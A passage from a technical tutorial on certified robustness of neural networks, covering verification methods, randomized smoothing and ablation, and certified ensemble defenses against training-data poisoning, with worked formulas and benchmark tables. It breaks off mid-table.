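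The failure at 0.1 is a false alarm. The calculation combined the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and no input has both values. Errors of this kind accumulate from layer to layer, so plain ranges become useless in deep networks.

Better methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line 0.75(z + 0.1). Replacing h₂ by this line gives:

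**m ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 2.25(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) − 0.1 = −1.25x₁ + 3.25x₂ − 0.325**

The right side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.1. The margin is therefore always positive, so the certificate holds at the full budget of 0.1. The line happens to give the exact minimum margin in this example, but in larger networks the bound is usually lower than the true minimum.

### Exact verification, and why it is NP-complete

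An exact verifier either proves that no attack exists or finds one. In the example, it can split the inputs into those for which h₂ is off (x₁ ≤ x₂) and those for which h₂ is on. The network is linear in each case, so the smallest margin is easy to find. It is 0.9 with h₂ off and 0.1 with h₂ on, so the network is robust at this budget.

Only one unit was undecided here, so there were two cases. With k undecided units there can be 2ᵏ cases, so 50 units could give about 10¹⁵. Practical verifiers use solvers that rule out many cases at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

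In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit Katz and colleagues with the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Once someone has found an attack, it is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, because ReLU units can encode the puzzle. Let inputs a and b be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 if at least one is true and 0 if neither is. With more units to express the remaining conditions and penalize values strictly between 0 and 1, one can build a network that has an attack exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

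### How the methods compare

Another approach is to design the network so that certification is trivial. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. If every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole network. Brau and colleagues give the certified L2 radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, and computing it takes only one run of the network. Ordinary networks without standard attention layers also have Lipschitz constants, but the product of the constants of all layers is usually so large that the certified radius is close to zero.

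| Method | Usual norm | Cost for one input | Certainty | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | L2 | 10,000 to 100,000 runs | Holds with a chosen probability, often 99.9% | Any |
| Bound propagation | L-infinity | A few runs with simple ranges, more with tighter bounds | Certain, but may miss robust inputs | Small to medium |
| Exact verification | L-infinity | Can grow exponentially | Certain, and finds an attack if one exists | Small |
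| Lipschitz-bounded network | L2 | One run | Certain, but may understate the radius | Up to 2 billion parameters, with special layers |

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact verification method had handled more than about 100,000 units, and that networks of that size could be verified only if they were trained in a way that made them less capable. Brau and colleagues report that research now concentrates on incomplete methods.

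The norms in the table are conventions more than strict limits, but they affect the choice of method. When every sensor reading may change slightly, a range for each reading describes the threat directly. For a large photograph with an L2 budget, smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks are the realistic choices.

### Hiding pixels instead of blurring them

Randomized ablation suits an attacker who may change a few pixels completely, whereas Gaussian noise and ranges do not. It hides most of the image in each copy, keeping only k randomly chosen pixels out of d. The base classifier labels each copy, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

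An attacker who changes r pixels can influence a vote only if that copy kept at least one of them. The probability of this is:

**Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)**

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. If A's vote share is at least p before the attack, it is at least p − Δ afterward, so the certificate holds when p − Δ is above 1/2. For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 of them and p = 0.9, then for r = 8, Δ is 0.378 and A keeps at least 52.2% of the votes. For r = 9 the lower bound drops to 48.6%, so the certificate covers changes to at most eight pixels, whatever values the attacker gives them.

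Partition ensembles, the subject of the next section, derive from ablation. They hide training examples, rather than pixels, from each base classifier, so a poisoned example can affect only some of the votes.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most recent progress on large images has come from better base classifiers, since the formula for the radius has not changed. In 2022 Carlini and others put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, so they can clean each noisy copy before classification. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues instead trained a single network to give matching internal representations to an image at different noise levels, so it needs no separate cleaning step.

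Lipschitz-bounded networks have also grown. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to 2 billion parameters by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, so that they preserve distances exactly. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by L2 radius, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
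| Smoothing in 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) | – | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, σ = 0.5 (tested by Sun and colleagues) | – | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Smoothing with a single network (Lei and colleagues) | – | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| LipNeXt, certain | 41.2% | – | 22.4% | – |

Cohen et al. and Lei et al. chose the best noise level for each radius, so each of their rows combines results from more than one classifier. The diffusion row uses one fixed noise level, and its zero occurs because the largest radius that sampling could certify was 1.60. The two LipNeXt figures also come from separately trained models. Lei et al. tested 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so their result at radius 1.0 is too close to the diffusion result to rank the two.

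The size of the classifier also affects these comparisons. When Lei and colleagues ran the diffusion method themselves with a smaller classifier, the method reached 41.4% at radius 1.0, 11 points below the result in the table. Their own largest model took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 copies. A smaller version with 10,000 copies took 6 seconds and reached 45.2%.

Lipschitz-bounded networks do much better on small images. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model, trained with additional synthetic images, has 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 68.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.28. Lei and colleagues reach 73.4% certified accuracy at 0.25 and 61.4% at 0.5, with 83.6% ordinary accuracy. A defender with small images may well prefer LipNeXt, which gives a certain answer from one run, to a method that adds a few points of certified accuracy but needs 100,000 runs.

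The best of these ImageNet classifiers has no certificate at radius 1.0 for nearly half the images, either because it misclassifies them or because the vote is too close.

### Smoothing in high dimension

The formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) does not contain the number of pixel values d, but dimension matters when the attacker may change every pixel, because an L2 radius of R covers L-infinity changes only up to R/√d. For a 224 × 224 color image, a radius of 1.0 covers changes of up to 0.0026 per value, about two-thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. To cover 8 steps with p = 0.99, a defender would need σ to be about 5.2, which is more than five times the distance from black to white and too much noise for any classifier to recognize much.

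Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote share supports a ball of radius R and nothing beyond it, so a better way of converting the vote share into a certificate would not help. Other kinds of noise have the same problem if the noise is independent across pixels, because a black-box certificate has to allow for a base classifier that depends only on average brightness. Averaging d pixel values shrinks the noise by a factor of √d, so an attacker can push the average past the classifier's threshold by brightening each pixel very slightly.

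Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images also tolerate more noise. Enlarging a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 turns each original pixel into a block of 16. Averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large before the content becomes equally hard to see. The L2 radius then grows fourfold, as does √d, so the L-infinity radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore does not by itself ruin the method, but it does not make the L-infinity radius large either. The argument is weaker when the additional pixels contain detail that the classifier needs.

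The weakness of the conversion also matters less because the alternatives have trouble with large networks too. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites earlier work that got the best certified L-infinity results by converting L2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing.

Diffusion models offer another way to tolerate more noise, though the benefit shrinks as the noise level σ grows. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model misestimates the noise and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier to handle such images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at an L2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

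Raising σ makes it possible to certify images at larger radii, but fewer are certified at small radii. Sun and colleagues therefore let σ vary with the input. This would normally break the proof, because an attacker could change σ by changing the image. They proved, and checked in the proof language Lean, that the certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. A second smoothed model selects σ and certifies a radius within which that selection stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this one and the classifier's own. The method takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing. On ImageNet it certified 17.0% of images at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certified none, but it did slightly worse than the fixed σ at every smaller radius they tested.

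### Applying the formula to malware

A certificate can easily go wrong outside the setting of its theorem, as an example from malware detection shows. The detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) represents each Windows program by 2,381 features, sorted into groups of about 50. To make a noisy copy, Giri and colleagues set 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to a tenth of the remaining features. They take a vote over 50 copies and compute the radius as σΦ⁻¹(p).

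Cohen's theorem requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but here most features receive none. Suppose the base classifier labels a program malicious whenever one particular feature exceeds 4.99, and a malicious program has the value 5.00. The feature survives without noise in 72% of copies and receives noise in 8%. The classifier labels all of the first group and about half of the second malicious, or about 76% of all copies. With a large enough sample, the formula gives a radius of about 0.21, but lowering the feature by only 0.02 removes nearly all those votes and changes the answer. A valid certificate would need the counting argument for ablation or a new proof for the mixed noise.

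The smoothed detector performed well in an empirical test, though the results are not certified accuracy. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious programs with a tool that changes the code but not its behavior, then altered 40% of the feature groups. The ordinary detector caught 84.1% of the programs, and the smoothed one caught 99.6%.

Delattre and colleagues derived a new proof for a safety filter that judges an image and its text together. The two can be harmless separately but harmful together, and an attacker may alter both. They show that separate certificates for the image and the text cannot simply be combined to certify the pair, because the worst-case classifier can respond to both changes at once. Their joint certificate applies the Neyman-Pearson ratio to the two kinds of noise together. It covers a stated number of changed words and changes to the image within an L2 radius.

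### One fixed model and clean training data

Each of these certificates applies to one fixed network f. In smoothing, all 100,000 votes come from f, and only the noise is random. In bound propagation, the weights are known numbers. If poisoning leads to a different network f′, neither the votes nor the bounds computed for f apply to it.

A defender who certifies f′ without knowing about the poisoning will get valid certificates for f′. If the attacker has made f′ label a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign, smoothing may certify the wrong label with a large radius. Certification can also fail to reveal a backdoor, since an image that the trigger changes by more than R lies outside the certified region. Poisoning can shrink the certified radii of correctly classified inputs as well.

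The certificate assumes clean training data for every trained component. A smoothed classifier that first passes inputs through a diffusion model depends on both networks' training data, and the method of Sun and colleagues adds a third network to choose σ. Randomizing the input can't protect any of these networks against poisoning. That requires randomizing or dividing the training data, as in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which applies smoothing to the training labels.

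## Certifying bagging and partition ensembles against poisoned data

Ensembles can certify predictions without retraining on every D′ in B(D), which would be infeasible, because they limit how many classifiers each training example can affect. Suppose a defender trains 1,000 base classifiers, gives each training example to only one of them, and predicts by majority vote. Ten poisoned examples can then change at most ten votes, so they cannot change a prediction that wins by 900 votes to 100. This argument does not depend on how the classifiers learn, so it also works for deep networks.

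Statisticians developed ordinary ensembles to improve accuracy, which favors large, overlapping subsamples. Levine and Feizi cite a recommendation to give each classifier half of the data. One poisoned example would then reach half of the classifiers, and no certificate would be possible. Certified ensembles use far smaller subsamples, which lowers their accuracy somewhat.

In 2020, two groups independently worked out how to certify ensembles against poisoned training data. Levine and Feizi divided the training set into disjoint parts, while Jia and colleagues drew random subsamples from it.

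### Deep Partition Aggregation step by step

Levine and Feizi's method, Deep Partition Aggregation, works as follows with m parts:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a whole number that depends only on that example. Divide it by m and use the remainder as the number of the example's part.
2. Train one base classifier on each part, with a procedure that always turns the same set of examples into the same classifier.
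3. To classify x, run all m classifiers and return the label with the most votes. If labels tie, return the one with the lowest class number.

For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. If a digit's pixel values add up to 26,417 and there are 1,200 parts, the remainder is 17, so the digit goes to part 17.

The hash must not depend on an example's position in the dataset. If the first 50 examples went to one part, the next 50 to another and so on, an attacker could insert a single example at the front and push one example across every boundary, changing all 1,200 parts. With a hash that ignores position, the insertion changes only the part that receives the new example.

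To make neural network training deterministic, Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training, so that their original order has no effect, and use the part's number as the random seed. The training code they had adopted also rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set, which would have made every base classifier depend on every example. They computed the constants separately for each part instead.

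In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) report that some researchers assumed an attacker can easily aim poison at a chosen base classifier because the defense hashes each example by its pixel sum. They propose a weighted sum with random weights, which is harder to manipulate. The certificate is valid with either hash because its proof already allows for the worst-case placement of every poisoned example.

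### Why half the vote gap is safe

Let A be the winning label, with n_A votes, and let n_B be the votes for some other label B. Let t_B be 1 if B would win a tie against A, and 0 otherwise. The certificate is:

**ρ = ⌊(n_A − max(n_B + t_B)) / 2⌋**

The maximum runs over all labels other than A, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi prove that every D′ whose symmetric difference from D is at most ρ gives the same prediction. The proof has four steps:

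- Inserting or deleting an example changes the contents of exactly one part. If D and D′ differ in at most ρ examples, at most ρ parts differ.
- An unchanged part produces the same base classifier as before, which casts the same vote. At most ρ votes therefore change.
- The most damaging change moves a vote from A to B. That takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap shrinks by at most 2 per changed vote, or 2ρ in all.
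- By the formula, 2ρ is at most n_A − n_B − t_B. After the attack, A is therefore still ahead of B, or level with B and favored by the tie rule.

If A has 900 votes and B has 100, an attacker who moves 400 votes (half the gap) from A to B produces a tie at 500 each. The certificate is therefore 400 when A wins ties. When B wins ties, the formula gives (900 − 101)/2 = 399.5, which rounds down to 399.

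A certificate of 400 covers 400 insertions or 400 deletions, but only 200 alterations. Altering an example usually changes its hash, which moves it from one part to another and can change two votes.

The certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty, and it can never exceed m/2. It is pessimistic because it assumes that one poisoned example can change any base classifier's prediction. Wang and Feizi tested an ensemble of 16 classifiers trained on 1.28 million photographs, which can certify at most eight insertions or deletions. They put a one-pixel black mark on 1,281 training photographs and gave them all the same label. An ordinary model then assigned that label to 67.4% of marked test images, while the ensemble did so for only 0.35%. When the mark was 16 pixels wide, however, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time against both. An ensemble can therefore withstand some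 attacks that use far more poison than its certificate covers, but it is guaranteed to withstand every attack only up to the certified size.

### When only the labels are suspect

Levine and Feizi also designed a variant for attackers who can flip labels but not alter the images. It sorts the images by pixel values, ignoring the labels, and assigns them to the parts in turn. Flipping a label can't move an image to another part, so each flip changes only one part.

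Since the images are trustworthy, Levine and Feizi first train a single network on all of them without labels, for example to predict how far each image has been rotated. Each base classifier is then trained on the features this network extracts, using only the labels in its own part. The formula for ρ stays the same, but ρ now counts flipped labels, so a vote of 900 to 100 is certified against up to 400 flips.

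In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi sorted the 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7 into two clusters without using labels, and gave each of 13,007 base classifiers a single labeled image. Each classifier votes for its image's label if the test image falls in the same cluster, and for the other digit otherwise. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all labels. This is possible because the clusters already separate the two digits almost perfectly, so the labels are needed only to determine which digit each cluster represents. The certificate does not cover an attacker who can add images, which might shift the clusters.

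In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that one label flip is enough to change a base classifier's prediction. They use knowledge of how each classifier learns to calculate how many flips it would take, then find the fewest flips that would change the ensemble's prediction. On MNIST, the median certificate covered 356 flips for an ensemble of 12 classifiers and 82 for one of 1,200.

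These figures apply to idealized, infinitely wide networks that adjust only slightly to each label, and the medians exclude misclassified images. Levine and Feizi's median for 1,200 ordinary networks was 485 flips, which includes all test images. So a large certificate does not require hundreds of classifiers, but small ensembles have not been shown to beat the best large ones.

### Bagging with small random subsamples

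Jia and colleagues train each base classifier on k examples drawn at random from D with replacement. (Levine and Feizi use k for the number of parts, but here it always means the subsample size.) Let p_A be the probability that a classifier trained on such a subsample votes for A, and p_B the probability that it votes for the runner-up. The certificate depends on the gap G = p_A − p_B.

Suppose an attacker alters r of the n examples. A subsample avoids all of them with probability u = (1 − r/n)^k. Subsamples that avoid them are as likely as before and produce the same classifiers. In the worst case, every classifier trained on any other subsample switches its vote from A to B. A's share of the vote then falls by 1 − u and B's rises by the same amount, so A still wins if G is greater than 2(1 − u).

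Deletions do less damage. Subsamples that contained a deleted example no longer occur, so A may lose their votes without B gaining them. A still wins if G is greater than 1 − u.

If an attacker inserts r examples into a training set of n, a subsample of k examples drawn with replacement avoids all the inserted ones with probability v = (n/(n + r))^k. Models trained on those subsamples vote in the same proportions as before the attack, and in the worst case all the other models vote for the runner-up, B. The original winner, A, still wins if vG > 1 − v, where G is A's original lead over B in vote share.

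Solving each condition for r gives the three corollaries that Jia and colleagues prove. The last column uses n = 60,000, k = 30 and G = 0.9.

| Attack | The prediction is safe if | Largest certified r |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations | r < n(1 − (1 − G/2)^(1/k)) | 1,183 |
| Deletions | r < n(1 − (1 − G)^(1/k)) | 4,432 |
| Insertions | r < n((1 + G)^(1/k) − 1) | 1,297 |

With 1,183 altered examples, 45% of subsamples contain at least one. If every model trained on those subsamples switched its vote from A to B, the gap of 0.9 would almost close.

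The corollaries come from a theorem that covers any mixture of the three attacks. If n′ is the size of the poisoned dataset, the prediction is safe when the following holds for every n′ from n − r to n + r:

**(n′/n)^k − 2((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^k + 1 < G**

In this example, the left side is largest at n′ = n as long as r is below about 1,417, and setting n′ = n gives the condition for alterations. The certificate against a mixed attack is therefore also 1,183. For the same reason, the curves for alterations and mixed attacks coincide in the experiments of Jia and colleagues.

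The original theorem also subtracts two small rounding terms from G, because the probability of any set of subsamples is a multiple of 1/n^k. Here 1/n^k is below 10⁻¹⁴³, so the rounding terms make no practical difference. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, prove a version without them. They also extend the certificate to sampling without replacement and to including each example independently with a fixed probability. For a dataset of 50,000 and subsamples of about 1,000, all three sampling methods require nearly the same vote gap.

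Jia and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight. For any r above the certified number of changes, some learning algorithm would produce the same vote probabilities on the clean data, yet A would lose or tie after an attack on r examples. This algorithm votes for A on every subsample that the attack will remove and for B on every subsample that contains poison. As with the Neyman-Pearson bound for smoothing, the actual ensemble may withstand more changes than the certified number, but the vote probabilities alone are not enough to prove it.

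### Estimating the vote from 1,000 models

There are 60,000³⁰ possible subsamples, too many to calculate p_A and p_B exactly. Jia and colleagues instead train N = 1,000 base classifiers, count their votes for each test input, and compute a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B. They use the same 1,000 classifiers for all 10,000 MNIST test digits.

Using the same trained classifiers for every test input saves a great deal of training, but the confidence bounds have to allow for it. Jia and colleagues want at least a 99.9% chance that all 10,000 certificates are correct at once. They therefore divide the permitted error of 0.001 by 10,000 test inputs, and again by ten because each input has a bound for each of the ten classes. Each bound may then fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸.

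Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 classifiers vote for A and 100 for B, with k = 30. Dividing the error over more inputs lowers the certificate:

| Case | Error allowed per bound | p_A at least | p_B at most | Alterations certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities known exactly | – | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1,013 |
| One test input | 10⁻⁴ | 0.860 | 0.140 | about 890 |
| 10,000 test inputs | 10⁻⁸ | 0.838 | 0.162 | about 820 |

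With 10,000 test inputs, the lower bound for p_A is only 0.982 even if all 1,000 classifiers agree, so the certificate covers at most 1,300 alterations.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) objects that a deployed service has no fixed number of inputs, so the total chance of a false bagging certificate keeps growing. Dividing the allowed error among a billion inputs would lower the limit for a unanimous vote only from 1,300 alterations to 1,258, but the defender has to choose the number of inputs in advance. Partition certificates avoid this problem because they have no sampling error.

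The bagging certificate applies to an ideal ensemble that counts the votes from every possible subsample. The 1,000 trained models only estimate that ensemble's answer. As with smoothing, an attack within the certified budget can bring the ideal vote close to a tie, and the 1,000 models may then abstain or give a different answer.

The attacker must also be unable to predict the random draws. With 1,000 subsamples of 30, each digit appears in an average of 0.5 models, so altering 100 digits without knowing the draws would affect about 49 models. An attacker who knew the draws could alter the 100 digits that appear most often and affect about a third of the models. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) chooses the subsamples with a hash, which makes them reproducible and brings bagging closer to partitioning.

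Very small subsamples can also leave classes missing or unbalanced. If the ten digits are equally common, about 37% of random subsamples of 30 examples lack at least one digit, and a classifier trained on such a subsample can hardly learn the missing digit. Chen and colleagues found that base classifiers tend to predict the most frequent class in their subsample, which splits the vote, so they rebalance the classes during training.

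### The MNIST results of 2020

Levine and Feizi's MNIST results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the number of parts affects accuracy and robustness. The median certificate is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Method | Parts | Digits per part | Accuracy of one base classifier | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 insertions or deletions |
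| Deep Partition Aggregation | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 insertions or deletions |
| Label-flip variant | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 flips |
| Label-flip variant | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 flips |

Increasing the number of parts from 1,200 to 3,000 raises the largest possible certificate from 600 to 1,500. The median for general attacks rises only from 448 to 509, because base classifiers trained on 20 digits disagree much more often. With the label-flip variant, the median rises by a third because every classifier can use all the images.

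An ensemble can be right 93% of the time when its classifiers are right only half the time, because the wrong votes are spread over nine other digits. Voting helps less if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. When Levine and Feizi gave all 3,000 classifiers in the label-flip variant the same random seed, the average classifier's accuracy rose to 59.3%, but the ensemble's accuracy fell to 91.6%.

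In bagging, the subsample size k controls the same trade-off. A larger k makes each base classifier more accurate but also more likely to be trained on poisoned data. With 100 altered digits, 4.9% of subsamples contain at least one when k = 30, and 15.4% do when k = 100. The largest number of alterations that a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can be certified to withstand falls from 1,300 at k = 30 to 393 at k = 100. Jia and colleagues used k = 30 by default, but their best-known result, a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples, used k = 100.

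### Why the headline numbers differ

Levine and Feizi's headline MNIST figure for partitioning was more than 500 insertions or deletions, the budget at which certified accuracy has dropped to half. Jia and colleagues' figure for bagging was 100 poisoned examples, with a certified accuracy of 91.1%. These figures don't show that partitioning is five times as robust, because they correspond to different accuracies and count changes differently. One altered digit counts as two changes for Levine and Feizi and as one for Jia and colleagues.

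Wang and colleagues repeated the partition experiment with 1,200 parts and reported certified accuracy at several budgets. It was 94.1% at a symmetric difference of 50, 92.1% at 100, 86.5% at 200 and 61.8% at 400. This makes it possible to compare the methods on the same attack:

| Attack on MNIST | Partitioning, 1,200 parts | Bagging, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 digits inserted | 92.1% | at least 91.1% |
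| 100 digits altered | 86.5% | 91.1% |

The methods are about equally good against insertions, but bagging is better against alterations because an altered digit can affect two parts of a partition, whereas in bagging it replaces the original only where that was drawn. The two groups used different networks, so a one-point gap means little. The bagging figures also have a 0.1% chance of error, while the partition figures have none. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that partitioning clearly outperformed random sampling.

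Disjoint parts give only a slightly weaker bound than random subsamples. Levine and Feizi consider 200 flipped labels in a dataset of 60,000, with 50 labels per classifier. Random selection without replacement would poison 15.4% of the classifiers, and disjoint parts at most 16.7%. Using disjoint parts also removes the need for confidence bounds, which matters more for poisoning than for evasion because each additional vote in a poisoning defense requires training another model.

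### How many parts the data can support

MNIST suits these methods unusually well because a network can learn to recognize many digits from a few dozen examples. Wang and Feizi tested partitioning on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. A single network classified 52.5% of test images correctly, compared with 35.9% for an ensemble of three and 18.3% for an ensemble of 16. Despite this loss of accuracy, the ensemble of 16 can certify at most eight insertions or deletions.

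The loss was smaller on an easier task, in which the right class only had to be among the model's top 100 guesses out of 1,000. Accuracy on this task fell from 97.0% for the single network to 83.2% for the ensemble of 16.

Voting did less to make up for weak base classifiers here than it had on MNIST. A single small network trained on a sixteenth of the data reached 10.9% accuracy, not far below the ensemble's 18.3%. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest training one base classifier on a fraction 1/m of the data before building an ensemble of m parts. If its accuracy is unacceptable, the ensemble's probably will be too.

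Graphs, in which each example is linked to others, are even harder to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) splits the links of a citation network into parts and finds that a plain ensemble with more than about 30 parts does worse than a neural network that ignores the links. The paper's own method restores accuracy to 70–80% in most cases. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition-based certificates to models that generate text.

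### Smoothing and bagging side by side

Certificates for randomized smoothing and bagging use the same reasoning. Smoothing counts one network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, while bagging counts many networks' predictions on the unaltered input. In both cases, the certifier calculates how much the random samples before and after the attack overlap, and assumes worst-case predictions for the rest.

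This calculation is simple for bagging because a subsample either contains a poisoned example or does not. With Gaussian noise, however, an attack changes how likely each noisy copy is but not which copies are possible, so the certifier has to compare probabilities.

| | Randomized smoothing | Bagging | Deep Partition Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs between votes | Noise added to x | Random subsample of D | Part of D, chosen by a hash |
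| What stays the same | The trained network | The input x | The input x |
| Cost of one more vote | One run of the network | Training and running one more model | Training and running one more model |
| Typical number of votes | 100,000 for each input | 1,000 models for all inputs | 1,200 models for all inputs |
| What the certificate limits | L2 change to x | Examples altered, inserted or deleted | Examples inserted or deleted |
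| Chance of a false certificate | 0.1% for each input | 0.1% for a whole test set | None |

The error rates in the last row measure different things. For a smoothing certifier, the 0.1% chance of error applies to each certificate, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be false on average. For bagging, 0.1% is the chance that at least one of the 10,000 is false.

Smoothing takes little computation to train because it needs only one network, trained on noisy images. Certification takes a lot because the noisy copies of one image can't be used to certify another, so the sampling must be repeated for every input. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image, or about 42 hours for a test set of 10,000.

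Ensembles need most of their computation for training and little for certification. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, training one classifier on 50 MNIST digits took about 20 seconds, so training 1,200 took 6.6 hours on one GPU. The classifiers are independent, so a defender with more GPUs can train them in parallel. After training, certifying a digit only requires running each classifier once and subtracting vote counts.

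The ensemble needs all 1,200 votes for every prediction, even when nobody wants a certificate. A smoothed classifier can often predict from 100 noisy copies of the input and use the full sampling only for inputs that need a certificate.

Smaller base classifiers reduce the computation an ensemble needs. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so Wang and Feizi divide the width by √m, which in theory makes m narrow networks need about as much computation as one wide one. On ImageNet, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single wide one. However, the narrow networks took longer to classify the 50,000 test images, 78 seconds compared with 14, because some layers do not shrink as quickly as the rest.

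Partitioning also makes the ensemble easier to update. Adding one example changes only one part, so the defender has to retrain only one classifier. Under ordinary bagging, the new example should have a chance of appearing in every subsample, so the defender would have to redraw the subsamples.

None of these ensembles protects against evasion. A poisoned training example affects only one of the 1,200 classifiers, but all of them receive the test input, so a small change to it could change every vote.

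## Enlarging an ensemble's certificate, and the limits on it

The partition certificate is half the vote gap between the top two labels. It assumes that every poisoned example does as much damage as possible, and it ignores the classifiers that voted for other labels. Several methods certify robustness to larger attacks while still treating each base classifier as a black box.

### Reusing each piece of the data

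In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues cut the training set into smaller pieces and use each piece more than once. They make md pieces where a plain partition has m parts, and train md classifiers on d pieces each. Every classifier still trains on about 1/m of the data, and every example still reaches 1/m of the classifiers. This helps because each example now reaches a known group of d classifiers, and the certifier can check how that group voted.

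Suppose A is the winner and B a rival. An attacker who takes over one classifier cuts A's lead over B by 2 if that classifier had voted for A, by 1 if it had voted for a third label, and by nothing if it had already voted for B. Adding these numbers over the d classifiers that use a piece gives the most damage that poison in that piece can do. The prediction is safe against r insertions or deletions if this holds for every rival B:

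**sum of the r largest damages ≤ n_A − n_B − t_B**

With m = 100 and d = 10, there are 1,000 classifiers. If 600 vote for A, 200 for B and 200 for other labels, A leads B by 400. If each poisoned example could flip ten votes from A to B, it would reduce that lead by 20, and the certificate would be 20, the same as for a plain partition with votes of 60, 20 and 20. But if six of the ten classifiers in each group voted for A, two for B and two for other labels, each poisoned example could reduce the lead by at most 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14, and the certificate would rise to 28. Real groups are less even, and the certificate has to account for the ones where poisoning would reduce the lead most.

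On CIFAR-10 with m = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.3% at 10 insertions or deletions, but only from 19.4% to 19.9% at 20. The gain shrinks at large budgets because a prediction can be certified there only if the vote is nearly unanimous, in which case almost every classifier the attacker reaches had voted for A. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 70%, but the method required training 1,600 classifiers instead of 50.

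### A second vote between the top two

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) makes use of the classifiers that voted for neither of the two leading labels. The first round is an ordinary vote. In the second, every classifier votes for whichever of the top two labels it scores higher. This requires the classifiers' scores as well as their answers, but no further training.

Suppose 100 classifiers label a photograph. Forty vote for "cat", 30 vote for "dog", and the other 30 votes are spread over eight labels, with at most four each. Cat wins ties. A partition ensemble using only this vote would have a certificate of 5. If 25 of the remaining 30 classifiers rank cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by 65 to 35, and the attacker must change 16 votes to reverse it.

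The certificate also has to cover less direct attacks:

- The attacker can knock cat out in the first round by lifting two other labels above it. Here that takes 19 changed votes.
- The attacker can take votes away from dog so that another label enters the run-off and beats cat there. If cat would beat each of the other eight labels by at least 70 to 30, this takes at least 21 changed votes.

The cheapest attack is still the direct one, so the certificate is 15, three times the original.

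The measured gains are smaller. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with m = 50. For the "boosted" results, Rezaei and colleagues trained several networks on each part from different random seeds and averaged their scores.

| Method | Networks trained | 5 insertions or deletions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain partition | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
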